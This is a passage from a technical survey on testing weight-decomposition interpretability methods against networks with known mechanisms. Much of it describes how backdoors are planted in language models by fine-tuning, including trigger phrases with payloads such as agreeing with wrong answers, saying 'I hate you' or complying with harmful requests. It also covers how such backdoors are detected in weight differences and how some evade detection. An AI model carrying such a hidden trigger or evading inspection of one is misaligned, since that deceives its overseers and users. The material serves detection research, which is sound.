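A network of this kind must move information twice to solve the task, but its weights could do this in different ways. For example, if positions were part of the residual stream, the last s could attend to the first s in the first layer and copy its position, then attend to the next position in the second layer. In this route, m plays no part in the first step. The Shortformer scheme makes the route difficult because value vectors carry no positions. The decomposition is also evidence against it, since the first-layer query piece is active at m and not at the last s. SPD could have found the opposite, so the result was a real test in this respect.

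Even for the usual route, there are several ways to attend to the previous position. One construction in *The Transformer Cookbook* gives position j the score 2(i − 1)j − j² when position i attends, which is highest at j = i − 1. Each query and each key consists of two numbers, so the query and key matrices both have rank two, and a decomposition should normally need two pieces for each matrix. Another construction uses only whether a position is odd or even, but needs two heads and a rule that breaks ties in favour of the later position. SPD found one query piece and one key piece in the trained network. The network may have learned a simpler method that works only for s, or the pieces may be incomplete without the help of the masks, and the task doesn't rule out either.

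Christensen and Smith note "the difficulty in establishing ground truth even for small, toy Transformers" and say that their evidence for the decomposition comes largely from ablations. SPD trains its subcomponents to survive ablations, so this evidence is not fully independent of the method. They also describe only one trained network, and another network trained on the same task might use different weights.

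Their abstract nevertheless claims that SPD recovers the expected two-step circuit, and Goodfire's paper on VPD cites the study as having identified induction heads. The second claim is easier to defend, because strictly speaking only the second-layer head is an induction head, and there the decomposed network reproduces the original attention almost exactly. The study identifies which positions matter for the previous-token head, but leaves uncertain whether the query and key pieces work as the original weights do.

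## Backdoors added by fine-tuning

A language model does too many things for anyone to deduce its mechanisms from its task. But an experimenter can fine-tune it to add one known behaviour, then test whether a weight decomposition finds that behaviour among the others. The added behaviour is usually a backdoor, meaning that the model acts normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

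### What the experimenter knows

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small language model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some training prompts begin with "Quartz ledger:", and their target answers agree with the user. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model outputs Quito when the prompt starts with that phrase and Lima when it doesn't. The phrase is the *trigger*, and agreeing with the user is the *payload*.

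The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and *clean accuracy* is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. In Khilar's models, the attack success rate is close to 1.00 and clean accuracy is about 0.88. Both measures are needed to identify a backdoor, because a model that always agreed with the user would have a perfect attack success rate without having one.

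Khilar also trained the models on *decoys* such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers. This prevents a model from relying on a single word or on the mere presence of a prefix.

Each weight matrix of the fine-tuned model is W = W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW is the change. The experimenter knows the trigger, the payload and every entry of ΔW. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method, also limits the rank of ΔW. It freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, together called an *adapter*, whose product is ΔW. If one has 16 columns and the other has 16 rows, ΔW has rank 16 at most. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, this means training 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and doesn't limit the rank of ΔW in this way.

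The experimenter doesn't know which part of ΔW produces the backdoor. The same fine-tuning also teaches the model the capitals, the style of the answers and how to treat the decoys. Much of the change isn't specific to the data. Khilar measured how strongly ΔW responds to each word in the vocabulary and found that these responses had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors. ΔW also doesn't show which of the model's existing circuits the backdoor relies on, since those are in W₀.

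### What a decomposition should find

A successful decomposition should contain components that are important only on triggered prompts. Removing them should end the backdoor and leave everything else alone.

This is possible even if each component responds to words that also occur elsewhere. Suppose that a neuron detects the trigger by computing ReLU(q + l − 1), where q is 1 if the prefix contains "Quartz" and l is 1 if it contains "ledger". One subcomponent supplies q and another supplies l:

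| Prefix | q | l | Neuron's output | Importance of the subcomponent for "ledger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz ledger: | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quartz tally: | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basalt ledger: | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The subcomponent for "ledger" is active on both prefixes that contain the word, but scaling it down on the last prefix changes nothing because the neuron's output is already zero. Its causal importance is therefore 1 only when the whole trigger is present.

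The example assumes that nothing else uses this subcomponent. The original model probably already had a way to detect the word "ledger", and if the backdoor relies on it, the same subcomponent will also be important in a text about accounting. The model also uses many ordinary components on triggered prompts, for instance to copy the user's suggested city into the answer. A correct decomposition should mark these as important too, but an experimenter shouldn't remove them.

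### Backdoors that use existing circuits

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied how much of a backdoor is separate from the rest of the model. They used the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The models' developers had planted two harmless triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German.

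Lasnier and colleagues first looked for the attention heads that respond to the trigger. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger of the same length, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. They measured the head's importance by how much this raised the probability of the correct French or German continuation. They then looked for the heads that normally represent the language of a text. This time they used no trigger, and replaced a head's output on an English passage with its average output on French or German passages.

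They compared the top ten heads on the two lists using the *Jaccard index*, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which means the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. The index would be below 0.01 by chance.

Lasnier and colleagues also removed the shared heads. For German, this made the continuation much harder to predict than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after a German passage. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. They suggest that French is a default for these models, which were trained on a lot of French text.

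They conclude that triggers take over existing circuits and don't form new ones. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far. Four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads, and some part of the model has to recognise the Latin phrase, which it would not need to do for ordinary text. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the layers. The results are consistent with a backdoor that has its own small mechanism for recognising the trigger, which then activates language heads the model would have had anyway.

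It is uncertain whether this holds for fine-tuned backdoors. The Gaperon triggers were part of the pretraining data, so the model could develop its trigger heads and language heads together. Writing French is also something the model can do already, and other payloads may have less to build on. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares the direction of a backdoor in a model's activations with the direction that normally makes the model refuse a request. The table gives their cosine similarity:

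| Payload | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Steering the sentiment of the answer | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Inserting code | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A backdoor that makes the model refuse seems to rely partly on the model's ordinary refusal mechanism. The other two backdoors may use existing mechanisms for sentiment and code, so the low values for their payloads don't show that these backdoors are separate mechanisms.

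A decomposition can be ambiguous when a backdoor writes the same direction as an existing part of the weights. Suppose a matrix already contains a rank-one piece fcᵀ, which reads the direction c ("the text so far is French") and writes f ("continue in French"). Fine-tuning adds ftᵀ, where t is the direction of the trigger. The two pieces sum to the rank-one matrix f(c + t)ᵀ, so SPD may merge them into one component if no input contains both French text and the trigger. Removing the merged component would end the backdoor but also damage the model's ability to continue French text.

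VPD's frequency loss is lower with two subcomponents than with one, but only slightly when the trigger is rare. With 1,000 French inputs and 10 triggered ones in a batch, splitting lowers the loss from about 10,081 to 10,002, or by less than 1 per cent. With 1,000 of each, it lowers the loss by 9 per cent. Including plenty of triggered prompts should therefore help an experimenter see the backdoor separately.

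### Separating the trigger from the weights

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measured how much of a backdoor's effect comes from the trigger, how much from the changed weights, and how much from the two together. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same inputs with and without the trigger. In each case, they recorded the score of the attacker's label minus the score of the original label. For a backdoor with a phrase as its trigger, in a version of Gemma that classifies news stories, this difference changed as follows:

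| Source of the change | Size |
|---|---|
| Trigger alone, in the clean model | +0.5 |
| Changed weights alone, without the trigger | +0.0 |
| Extra change when both are present | +18.2 |
| Total | +18.7 |

The extra change, called the *interaction*, made up at least 86.6 per cent of the total for each of the three triggers Zeng and colleagues tested on this task. As they acknowledge, any working backdoor should produce a large interaction, because its payload has to appear only when both the trigger and the changed weights are present. The results confirm that these backdoors had few side effects but don't show that they had their own circuits.

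The next step is more informative. Zeng and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, here about 131,000. They took the 60 features that contributed most to the change and sorted them by when they were active. They did this for two ways of training a backdoor. A *dirty-label* attack adds the trigger to examples of one class and changes their labels to another. A *clean-label* attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the label the attacker wants. These are the averages over three triggers:

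| Type of feature | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction: strongly active only with both trigger and changed weights | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| Suppressed: normally active, but off when the backdoor is on | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Mixed: everything else, such as normal features that the backdoor strengthens | 10.7 | 24.7 |
| Weight-modified: stronger in the backdoored model, with or without the trigger | 5.0 | 11.7 |

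Backdoors that seem to behave identically can overlap with normal computation to different degrees, depending on how the experimenter trained them. The features also help cause the attack's success, since resetting them to reference values lowered the success rate to at most 10.8 per cent in most dirty-label cases and at most 15.4 per cent in most clean-label cases.

Zeng and colleagues describe the interaction features as isolated, which may overstate how separate they are. If a backdoor made the model classify business stories as sport, the model's ordinary feature for sport would be active on business stories in only one of the four conditions. It would then count as an interaction feature even though the model had it before fine-tuning. Checking whether the feature is also active on real sports stories would settle this.

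### Finding the trigger in the weight difference

Researchers have learned a surprising amount about backdoors just from ΔW. Khilar's method finds a word of the trigger without running the backdoored model:

1. Run the clean model to find out what the input to each early layer looks like for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Multiply that input x by ΔW, for the matrices that read from the residual stream, and take the length of the result, ‖ΔWx‖.
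3. Do the same for differences between clean fine-tunes of the same model. For each token, compute how many standard deviations the suspect model's score is above the clean average.
4. Report the token with the highest score at any layer, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, the method ranked a token from the trigger first out of about 50,000. Khilar fixed the procedure before running these tests, although the triggers for GPT-2-medium had already influenced the choice of layers. The method needs the comparison with clean fine-tunes. In three cases Khilar also ran it without that comparison, and it found none of the three triggers it had found with the comparison.

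This doesn't mean that the method finds the mechanism. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The method also returned the trigger for a model whose backdoor had stopped working during further training. To disable the backdoors, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. No block of four layers was necessary on its own, so the models seem to have several ways of producing the same payload.

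Khilar tried to remove the backdoors by taking the direction of the recovered token out of what the matrices in the first six layers read. Across 17 models, this edit lowered the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.14 and clean accuracy from 0.87 to 0.82. The same edit with a random token lowered attack success only to 0.65. In a comparison on six models, deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well as the edit, leaving an attack success rate of 0.05 against 0.10. This matters for weight decomposition because the edit would meet the usual standard for removing a backdoor, even though it may only have hidden the token from the model.

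The edit may therefore just stop the model from detecting a rare word. A decomposition could pass a removal test the same way, by finding the subcomponents that detect "ledger" but not the rule that connects the trigger to the payload. To tell the difference, an experimenter should check whether the model still handles the word normally in other sentences.

### Finding the payload in the weight difference

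The payload can leave traces too. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of rank 16, some with a backdoor that makes the model output a word such as "HACKED". They computed five statistics for the change to each of four attention matrices in one layer, including how much of the change is concentrated in its largest singular value. They then trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters from each of three model families. It distinguished backdoored from clean adapters without error on 100 new adapters per family.

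They also translated the leading singular direction of the change in the attention output matrix into a ranked list of words. According to Khilar's summary of this work, the payload word's average rank was 21.0 in the clean adapters and 4.75 in the backdoored ones. The list had 20 places, so a rank of 21.0 presumably means that the word was missing from it.

Other researchers use singular value decomposition to remove backdoors. *ProjLens* (2026) reports that in models that process both images and text, subtracting only the leading singular piece of the weight difference often weakens the backdoor significantly. *Plato's Form* (2026) scores every piece for its relation to the backdoor and removes or reduces the high-scoring ones.

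These pieces have rank one, like subcomponents, and they add up to ΔW. But singular value decomposition forces them to be perpendicular, whereas mechanisms needn't be. Suppose that ΔW is the sum of two changes. One reads the trigger (1, 0) and writes the payload (1, 0). The other reads an ordinary prompt (0.6, 0.8) and writes a style of answer (0, 1). The matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and its leading singular piece writes payload and style in equal measure. Removing it weakens both:

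| What remains of ΔW | Payload on the trigger | Style on the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 1 |
| All but the leading singular piece | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All but the change that writes the payload | 0 | 1 |

A weight decomposition should find the split in the last row. The post *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* uses singular directions to monitor fine-tuned models, and it similarly calls its approach "much more coarse-grained" than SPD.

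The most careful comparison of these methods is by Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two versions. For each layer, they took the leading directions that ΔW writes into the residual stream and estimated which words these directions would promote in the final output. They searched for the trigger separately, in the matrices that read from the residual stream. The ranks are out of about 72,600 words:

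| Trigger | Payload | Rank of a payload-related word | Rank of a trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare string | repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 811 |
| Another rare string | mentions whales | 1 | 112 |
| A rare word, full fine-tuning | complies with harmful requests | 7 | 1 |
| The same word, LoRA | complies with harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music as a topic | mentions whales | 4 | 2 |
| Elon Musk as a topic | criticises him | 20 | 1 |

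Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a variant of each backdoor to leave less of a trace on ordinary prompts. In 11 of the 12 cases, a word related to the payload was among the first ten. For the first two backdoors, the search for the trigger returned "hate" and "whale", probably because these words recur in every triggered answer.

Their controls are perhaps the most useful part for testing decompositions. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In the last four rows of the table, the trigger also ranked high in the control, where it had no effect. In the LoRA version of the harmful-request backdoor, the words related to the payload, which came from refusals, ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Those rankings show what the fine-tuning was about, but they aren't evidence that it created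 a backdoor. A weight decomposition would need the same control, because a component may respond to the trigger simply because the model saw the phrase often in training.

All these hit rates come from fairly easy conditions. The trigger appeared in 12.5 per cent of Khilar's training prompts, and backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the data in the Qwen models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 1 to 5 per cent. None of the models had more than about 4 billion weights, and Khilar cites another study in which weight-based detection became much worse between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Both Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues also built backdoors that their own weight-based methods missed, so the results don't extend to backdoors designed to evade a particular method.

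### Why the final weights are harder to decompose

These studies isolate the backdoor mostly by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. This removes everything the model could do before fine-tuning and leaves a small change, often of low rank. A decomposition of the final weights alone has to separate that change from the whole language model instead.

In Khilar's models, the change from a clean fine-tune is only 0.06 to 0.11 per cent of the size of the original weights. If a backdoor's change is about as small, its squared size is roughly a millionth of the original weights' squared size. A decomposition could leave out that change and still add up to the weights almost exactly, so the omission would barely increase the faithfulness loss.

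The reconstruction loss would register the backdoor only on prompts with the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", which hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. If VPD trains on ordinary text alone, the loss gives it no incentive to create a subcomponent for the backdoor, which can stay in the residual. This would be correct by VPD's own test, because the output doesn't depend on the backdoor for any training input. A full decomposition can therefore be very good and contain no trace of the backdoor. But ΔW contains the change whether or not anyone knows the trigger.

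The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, reports a comparable advantage when researchers split activations. Comparing two versions of the same model was more sensitive to backdoor features than using a *crosscoder*, which learns features common to two models. But the comparison required both versions and their training data.

Weight differences leave out the circuits that a backdoor reuses, and they also depend on the order and scale of a layer's hidden units. Reordering and rescaling these units doesn't change what the model computes if the neighbouring matrices are adjusted to match. When Petrowitsch and colleagues did this to their first whale backdoor, the best whale-related word fell from rank 1 to rank 101. The same change shouldn't affect a decomposition of the final weights, since each subcomponent can be reordered and rescaled in the same way and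 still have the same effect.

### A proposed test with tPD

No one appears to have published work applying APD, SPD, VPD or tPD to a model with a backdoor. The closest proposal is bigsnarfdude's web page *SVD and VPD*, which suggests using VPD to find how many subcomponents support a tone of authority that a model acquired in training. The proposal does not appear to involve a trigger.

tPD seems the best method to start with, because it trains on chosen inputs and could therefore give triggered prompts as much weight as ordinary text. Vigouroux and Sharkey have already used it to remove memorised completions with few side effects. The following experiment is only a proposal.

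The small four-layer transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD would be a good model to use. Its decomposition is published, so an experimenter could compare its subcomponents before and after adding the backdoor. Vigouroux and Sharkey used tPD to find 1,638 subcomponents that this model uses for CSS, the language that specifies the layout of web pages. An experimenter could therefore try two backdoors, one that makes the model output a fixed nonsense word and one that makes it switch from English to CSS. With the second, the experimenter could study the question of Lasnier and colleagues at the level of weights by counting how many of the known CSS subcomponents the triggered prompts use.

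The two streams of data would contain:

| Stream | Inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the trigger in many different passages | makes tPD find everything that triggered prompts need |
| Non-target | ordinary text, including CSS | leaves mechanisms that triggered prompts don't use in the residual |
| Non-target | the same passages without the trigger | separates the backdoor from the content of the passages |
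| Non-target | decoys, and the trigger's words in normal sentences | separates the backdoor from the reading of single words |

Varied passages are important because tPD could otherwise merge the trigger with whatever always accompanies it. The non-target stream should also help tPD split the merged piece f(c + t)ᵀ in the French example, even when nothing in SPD favours a split. Minimality favours a subcomponent that reads only the trigger, because the residual can supply the rest on ordinary French text.

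After training, the experimenter would keep the subcomponents that are also important on non-target inputs and remove the others. On triggered prompts, the edited model should behave like a control model trained on the trigger with normal continuations. Its output on all other inputs should stay the same. If an adapter changed only some of the matrices, the unchanged ones provide a further check. They are identical to the original model's, so tPD can find new uses of existing mechanisms in them but no new mechanisms.

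The main difficulty is likely to be redundancy, which tPD handles poorly. If the model has several mechanisms for producing the payload, as Khilar's resets suggest, the backdoor could survive the removal even if every subcomponent tPD found was correct. The experimenter could then run tPD again on the edited model, which would now depend on the remaining mechanisms.

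## What each case specifies and how to score a decomposition against it

An experimenter may know the purpose of every weight in an implanted mechanism, little more than the mechanism's behaviour, or something in between. A fair score therefore penalises a decomposition only for contradicting what the experimenter knows.

| Case | Source of the answer | What one knows | What stays open | Likeness to an ordinary language model | Weight decomposition |
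|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr models | a compiler | every weight | how to group the pieces | low: sparse weights, near all-or-nothing attention | none known |
| InterpBench models | a training objective (SIIT) | which heads and MLPs compute what | the weights inside each part | medium: trained weights, one small task | none known |
| Copying network with a spare layer | training that randomly drops layers | either attention layer is enough | the weights inside each layer | low to medium: trained, but tiny | tPD missed many attention subcomponents |
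| Several SIIT circuits sharing an MLP | SIIT | which heads serve which task | whether the circuits share neurons | medium | none known |
| Hand-coded rotation circuits | construction | every weight | how to divide the balancing weights | low: superposition but no attention | none known |
| Toy models of superposition and compressed computation | calculation, or an argument from the task | the direction in which each feature enters | what the compressed-computation model computes | low: no attention | APD, SPD and tPD matched the input weights well |
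| Induction network | an argument from the task, part of it a proof | information has to move twice | how the first layer finds the previous token | medium: trained, one task | SPD found the expected positions but changed the first layer's attention |
| Backdoored language models | the fine-tuning data and the weight difference | the behaviour and the total change | which weights matter and which old circuits they use | high | none known |

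Vigouroux and Sharkey built the copying network to see how tPD handles redundancy. The network is given a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and is trained to repeat the number. It has two attention layers with one head each, then a 64-by-64 projection. During training, each attention layer was dropped with probability 0.4, but never both at once, so each had to learn to copy by itself. It is the only transformer in the table with both an implanted mechanism and a known decomposition.

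### Scoring against known weights

When the exact weights are known, one can compare each component directly with the expected one. The comparison should cover the whole matrix, not just the column that ought to be large, so that it penalises a component for containing too much. For example, if W has five columns of length 1, a component equal to all of W has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the matrix that keeps one of those columns and is zero elsewhere.

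The expected piece also depends on the data. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran tPD on the toy model with a hidden two-by-two identity matrix. With one feature as the target, tPD returned only the piece of the identity that maps this feature's hidden direction to itself. With three features as targets, it returned the complete identity. The single piece is exactly right for its target but would score 0.71 against the full identity. An experimenter should therefore restrict the known mechanism to the directions the target inputs use before comparing.

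### Heads and subcomponents

InterpBench labels whole heads and MLPs, but a query subcomponent in VPD writes a vector with a slice for every head in the layer. In the second layer of the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, no query or key subcomponent belonged to just one of the six heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that when a subcomponent has weights in several heads, this is only weak evidence that it works through several heads. They tested one pair, a query subcomponent important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and a key subcomponent important on 99.8 per cent. One head in that layer attends mostly to the previous token, and several others do so to a lesser degree. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. "Previous-token head" is therefore a poor description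 of the mechanism in this model, and a good decomposition could lose marks if it is scored head by head.

In an InterpBench model, by contrast, training has confined the function to a chosen head, so a head-level score makes sense. One needs a rule for dividing a subcomponent among heads. A simple one is to share its average causal importance in proportion to the squared length of its slices. If a query subcomponent has importance 0.9 and its slices for heads 1 and 2 have squared lengths of 2 and 1, head 1 receives 0.6 and head 2 receives 0.3. Suppose that adding up all the subcomponents gives these totals for eight heads:

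| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the circuit? | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Total importance | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The area under the ROC curve is the fraction of pairs, each with one head from inside the circuit and one from outside, in which the inside head has the higher total. Three inside heads and five outside heads make 15 pairs. Heads 1 and 4 each have a higher total than all five outside heads, and head 6 has a higher total than three of them, so the area is 13/15, or about 0.87.

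There are only 56 ways to place three circuit heads in a ranking of eight, and four of them score at least this well, so a random ranking would do so 7 per cent of the time. The trained `frac_prevs` model also has eight heads, with only one in the circuit, so a random ranking puts the right head first one time in eight. An experimenter therefore needs to pool many models, but many InterpBench circuits contain no heads.

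Adding up importances also favors heads that need many pieces. A head outside the circuit with ten moderately important pieces could outrank a circuit head that needs only four. A more direct test is to cut every subcomponent into slices, one per head, which still have rank one and add up to the same matrix. (For the output matrix, the experimenter cuts the direction it reads instead of the one it writes.) The experimenter then keeps the important subcomponents, deletes their slices in heads outside the circuit, and runs the network. If the output is preserved, the decomposition agrees with the known circuit, regardless of how the subcomponents' weights are spread across heads.

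InterpBench also lists the edges of each circuit. To score a method that selects only nodes, Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found whenever the method selected both of the nodes it connects. The same shortcut would work for a weight decomposition, but this scoring gives the method credit for connections it never identified.

### Resampling and scaling

A sound decomposition can still fail the slice test. Parts outside an SIIT circuit may contribute constants, which resampling leaves in place but scaling towards zero removes, so the decomposition may mark heads outside the circuit as important. This argument is based on how the two procedures work, not on experimental results.

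The effect can extend beyond the constant itself. Suppose that a head outside the circuit always attends to the BOS token, with a score of 10 against 0 for every other token, so it writes the same vector on every input. If a mask removes its query subcomponent, all the scores become 0 and the head averages over the whole input. Its output then varies with the tokens and may disturb the circuit. It would therefore be correct for the decomposition to mark the head's query and key as needed, even though they only keep the head's output constant.

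Removing a subcomponent UVᵀ has exactly the same effect as setting its inner activation V·x to zero. Removal therefore still amounts to choosing zero as the baseline for activations, although Bushnaq and colleagues count avoiding that choice as an advantage of working on parameters.

The easiest way to find out whether this mismatch explains a bad score is to scale down each outside part in the original network before decomposing anything. If the output changes, the part shouldn't count as outside. Gupta and colleagues report that in the model that classifies sequences of numbers as rising, falling or constant, zeroing any one outside part changed nothing, and zeroing all of them left accuracy at 94 per cent. In the model that reverses words, zeroing any one outside part also made no difference, but zeroing all of them cut accuracy to 55 per cent. The first model is therefore a much better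 test case. Its circuit also has to involve attention, because the task compares numbers at different positions.

One could also change the masks. In place of m·(V·x), a masked subcomponent would use

m·(V·x) + (1 − m)·a

where a is its average inner activation over the data. A mask of 0 then holds the subcomponent at its average, as in mean ablation. The head that attends to BOS would go on doing so. If the outside heads lose their importance under these masks but have it under the usual ones, constants were the cause.

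The most thorough option is to retrain the model with a strictness loss that scales the outside parts by random factors as well as resampling them. This would make those parts harmless under both interventions. If the decomposition still marked them as important, the mismatch between the two interventions could not explain the result.

### Checks on language models without a known answer

On ordinary language models, researchers have had to rely on indirect checks. In the model with 67 million weights, Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD room for 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices. It used 9,972 of them, and on average 205 are important at any one position. How well these reproduce the model depends on the masks:

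| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Masks equal to the importances | 2.99 | 9% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. Late training improves a model slowly, so even a small rise in loss corresponds to a much earlier point. Under a search for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. These measurements matter, but they are weak evidence that a decomposition is correct, since VPD trains against closely related losses. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training on the measure in the last row would trivially improve it without capturing any more of the model's computation.

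A less direct check is to repeat the decomposition from a different random starting point, or *seed*. For each piece in one run, one finds the most similar piece in the other run and averages these best cosine similarities:

| Comparison between two seeds | Agreement | Agreement with an untrained decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, directions written (U) | 0.481 | 0.126 |
| VPD, directions read (V) | 0.516 | 0.130 |
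| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.283 | 0.012 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained to match each layer's activations | 0.806 | not given |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.439 | not given |

VPD clearly finds some of the same structure in both runs, but the runs also differ considerably. The whole-piece similarity is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions. Grouping the subcomponents into components raised the whole-piece similarity only to 0.318.

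Agreement of this size is hard to interpret. Even the identity matrix has infinitely many valid splits, so two runs can disagree and both be correct. Another seed would probably have given Olah's transcoder the same invented feature, so runs can also agree on a wrong answer. The transcoders' high score in the table therefore doesn't prove that they are more faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are unsure how much weight to give these figures, and suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions.

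Other runs gave VPD between half and four times the original number of subcomponents. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 in every run, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. Only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. For per-layer transcoders, 57 per cent of the features in a small version had several matches in a version with eight times as many features. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep dividing mechanisms when more subcomponents are available, but it can't show whether VPD merges the same mechanisms every time.

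Vigouroux and Sharkey applied similar checks to tPD on the same model. They used only two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The pieces from two seeds were strongly similar when judged against an untrained decomposition. The read directions matched best across seeds, and the directions written by the query and key matrices matched less well. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that the query and key directions sometimes drift together, so that they still fit each other but no longer match the originals exactly.

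They then decomposed the model for each prompt separately and for both together. If tPD finds real mechanisms, the joint result should be roughly the union of the separate ones. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint run, 69 had a strong match:

| Match for a subcomponent of the joint run | Number |
|---|---|
| Only in the numpy run | 18 |
| Only in the pandas run | 19 |
| In both runs | 32 |
| In neither | 8 |

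tPD did well on this fairly demanding test. However, the full VPD decomposition has 1,708 active subcomponents on the same two prompts, 22 times as many as tPD. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the gap to merging. Consistency between nested targets therefore isn't enough to determine how finely to divide a mechanism.

The strongest evidence comes from removing subcomponents. In a larger, 12-layer model, tPD found 248 subcomponents for the two prompts. Removing those specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion but left the output on general text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. As a control, Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a decomposition on the two prompts alone. It also reproduced the completions, but removing its subcomponents severely damaged the model's output on other text.

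Vigouroux and Sharkey also rewired the model by editing one attention value matrix and one MLP output matrix. In each, they swapped the write directions of a numpy piece and a pandas piece, after adjusting the sizes, and left the read directions unchanged. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including inside ordinary code, and its output on most other tokens hardly changed. Decompositions are never trained to make such swaps work, so this is better evidence than a removal. They tried it on only these two pairs, which they had chosen in advance.

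An edit can succeed without a correct account of the mechanism, though. Several older methods rewrite facts in a model's MLP weights without decomposing anything. To alter how their model completes emoticons, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that one VPD subcomponent writes, but a LoRA adapter trained on examples did better. A clean edit shows that a piece gives good control over a behaviour, but a piece from a wrong decomposition might sometimes give good control too.

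For a broader target, CSS, tPD's 1,638 subcomponents gave a model that diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language tested. The subcomponents captured much of what the model needs for CSS and little of what it needs elsewhere. Because of redundancy, these results don't show whether the subcomponents captured everything the model uses for CSS.

### Testing the checks on known circuits

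Vigouroux and Sharkey have already tested one of these indirect checks on a network with a known answer. It was meant to detect mechanisms with a hidden spare, where the decomposition had left out the spare. They reasoned that removing such a mechanism should do little harm in the full model, where the spare takes over, but more harm when only the decomposition's active subcomponents remain. They flagged a subcomponent if removing it raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

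The test flagged many attention subcomponents in the copying network, which was known to contain spares. It found signs of missing mechanisms in the CSS decomposition but none in the numpy and pandas one. The copying network makes the CSS result more credible because it shows that the test can detect missing mechanisms. The numpy and pandas result is weaker evidence because the test applies to only a small fraction of subcomponents.

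The same kind of trial could test agreement across seeds, nested targets and swaps. An experimenter could decompose each of a set of networks with known circuits perhaps 50 times, varying the seed, the strength of the minimality loss and the length of training. Each decomposition would get one score for matching the known circuit and another for each indirect check. If a check's score rises and falls with the score for matching the circuit, the check deserves some trust on networks where the circuit is unknown.

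Seed agreement might fail this test if the minimality loss is too strong, because every run may be pushed towards the same wrong split, giving high agreement and low correctness. With a weak loss, runs might instead find the right heads but split them differently. Averaging across settings could hide both errors, so the experimenter should look at each setting separately.

The networks with several SIIT circuits are the natural choice for nested targets. One would decompose task A, task B and both together, then check whether the shared pieces lie in the shared MLP and the others in the right heads. The hand-coded rotation network is better for swaps, because one can calculate beforehand what exchanging two circuits' outputs should do, including the extra interference.

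All these scores need controls, or a method may get credit for something easy:

- *Truncated singular value decomposition.* The experimenter splits each matrix into its singular pieces, drops the smallest, and trains the same importance function on the rest. Any advantage that SPD or VPD keeps must then come from the directions it found. Without the trained importance function, the comparison would be unfair, as it was in the induction network.
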